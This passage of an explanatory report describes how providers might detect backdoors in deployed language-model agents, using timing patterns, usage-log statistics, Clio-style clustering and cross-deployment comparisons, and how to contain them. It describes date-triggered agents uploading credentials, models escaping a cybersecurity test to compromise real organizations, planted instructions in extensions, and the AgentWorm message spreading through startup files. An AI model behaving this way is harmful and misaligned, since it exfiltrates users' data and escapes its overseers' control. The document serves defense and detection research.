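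Merged models have more than one parent. For one merged model with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered each parent's share to within 0.011. If one parent had a backdoor, such an estimate would show how much of that parent went into the merged model, but not whether the backdoor still worked.

Finding every descendant of a model is difficult, even after the original is withdrawn. Matsuoka points out that modified versions and offline copies may stay in use, and that once a trigger leaks, anyone can use it against these models.

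### Why copies of one model look coordinated

Unlike real users, copies of a model do not act independently. If a bank and a hospital run the same weights with the same settings and prompt, they should get nearly the same answer. At a temperature of zero, any difference would normally come from small technical details in the computation. A coordination network that treated each copy as an account would connect the bank to the hospital and to every other customer with similar requests.

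In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, two separately released pre-trained models produced the same next token for 64% of random prompts. Similar answers therefore do not show that copies are acting together or that anyone has tampered with them.

A shared change is more informative when the requests do not explain it. The SilentCall agents, for example, started uploading login credentials when the system date reached 2026. If thousands of copies had the same backdoor and used their local date, those in California would change 21 hours after those in New Zealand. A news event or a faulty update would be unlikely to change copies at midnight in each time zone. But if all the copies used the same standard time, they would change together and look much like copies that had received an update.

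The company running the model could then replay an old request with only the date changed. If, over repeated runs, the agent uploads credentials only under the new date, the date is the cause. Investigators of influence operations cannot rerun a past week with one detail changed, so they must rely on natural experiments such as internet shutdowns.

A trigger phrase that reaches customers at different times would leave no such pattern. Each copy might misbehave once and then return to normal.

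### Looking for a shared change in usage logs

A provider can see changes that are too small for any one customer to notice. Suppose 10,000 customers each run 100 agent commands a day, and one command in 1,000 normally sends data to a new address. About 950 customers would see at least one such command on an ordinary day. If a backdoor caused one extra upload to a new address at each of 200 customers, few of them would have reason to worry, but the provider's daily count of these uploads would rise from about 1,000 to 1,200.

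If the commands were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 100, so 200 extra would stand out. Real usage varies more than that. If the total often rose or fell by 20% from day to day, the same increase would look normal. The destination might be a better clue. If 200 unrelated customers all started sending data to the same unfamiliar server, that infrastructure overlap would be suspicious even on a busy day.

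*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to search for patterns across conversations. It uses a language model to summarize each conversation, groups similar summaries, and gives each group a title that analysts can read without seeing the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category. On real data, it helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

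This is evidence that usage logs can expose coordination that is invisible in a single conversation. But the coordination was among users, and Claude was doing what they asked. A backdoored model might instead insert a security flaw while helping with an ordinary programming task. Grouping conversations by summaries of the user's request would place that one among thousands of harmless ones.

Clio's privacy rules also make rare events hard to see. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. If a backdoor affected one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million would contain about ten cases, and Clio would discard them at that threshold even if it grouped them correctly. A sample with about 50 cases would need five million conversations, which would cost roughly $2,440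 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues reported, $48.81 per 100,000. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than the privacy rules and the need to recognize the bad answers.

The published results also exclude business customers, including everyone who connects their own software to Claude. Many agents presumably run that way.

A more targeted search can find very rare behavior. Matsuoka describes Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own test runs, which followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had compromised real organizations. Two of the organizations it contacted had not noticed the compromise. A rule that discarded groups of fewer than 50 would have hidden all six runs, but Anthropic was looking for a specific kind of harm in its own tests and did not have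 to protect customers' privacy in the same way.

No one yet knows how well such a search would detect a real backdoor. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. A provider could measure the search's recall by planting a harmless backdoor in some test deployments and asking analysts who don't know the trigger to find the backdoor.

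### When the weights are not the cause

If many agents change behavior at once, the cause may also be something they share besides the model. An attacker can hide a conditional instruction in an agent's long-term memory, plugins or startup instructions. In July 2025 an attacker inserted destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant extension, where a check of the underlying model's weights would not have found them. A syntax error prevented the instructions from running.

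Comparing deployments can help find the source. If agents with a certain plugin change regardless of which model they use, the plugin is the likely cause. The model is more likely to be the cause if agents that share it change regardless of their plugins and memory. These comparisons require good records. Matsuoka recommends logging the model version, prompts, tool descriptions, proposed actions and network destinations in storage that the agent cannot alter.

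Matsuoka's main argument is that defenders can prevent large-scale damage without finding the hidden instruction. In this analysis, a destructive attack on many agents has six requirements besides a way to reach them all:

- The hidden instruction is present.
- It survives until the attacker needs it.
- Something triggers it.
- The agent has permission to act.
- A valuable target is within reach.
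- Containment and recovery fail.

Reliably blocking any one of these stops the attack. The first three are hard to rule out because doing so requires finding an unknown instruction or trigger. Ordinary security measures can address the others. For example, a separate program can block an agent from deleting files in bulk, and keeping backups out of the agent's reach prevents it from destroying them.

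These measures work only if people use them. In an experiment called AgentWorm, a malicious message spread between agents by writing itself into their startup files. Running the agents in a sandbox stopped the full chain of infection in every test. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined for the agent software had the sandbox turned on.
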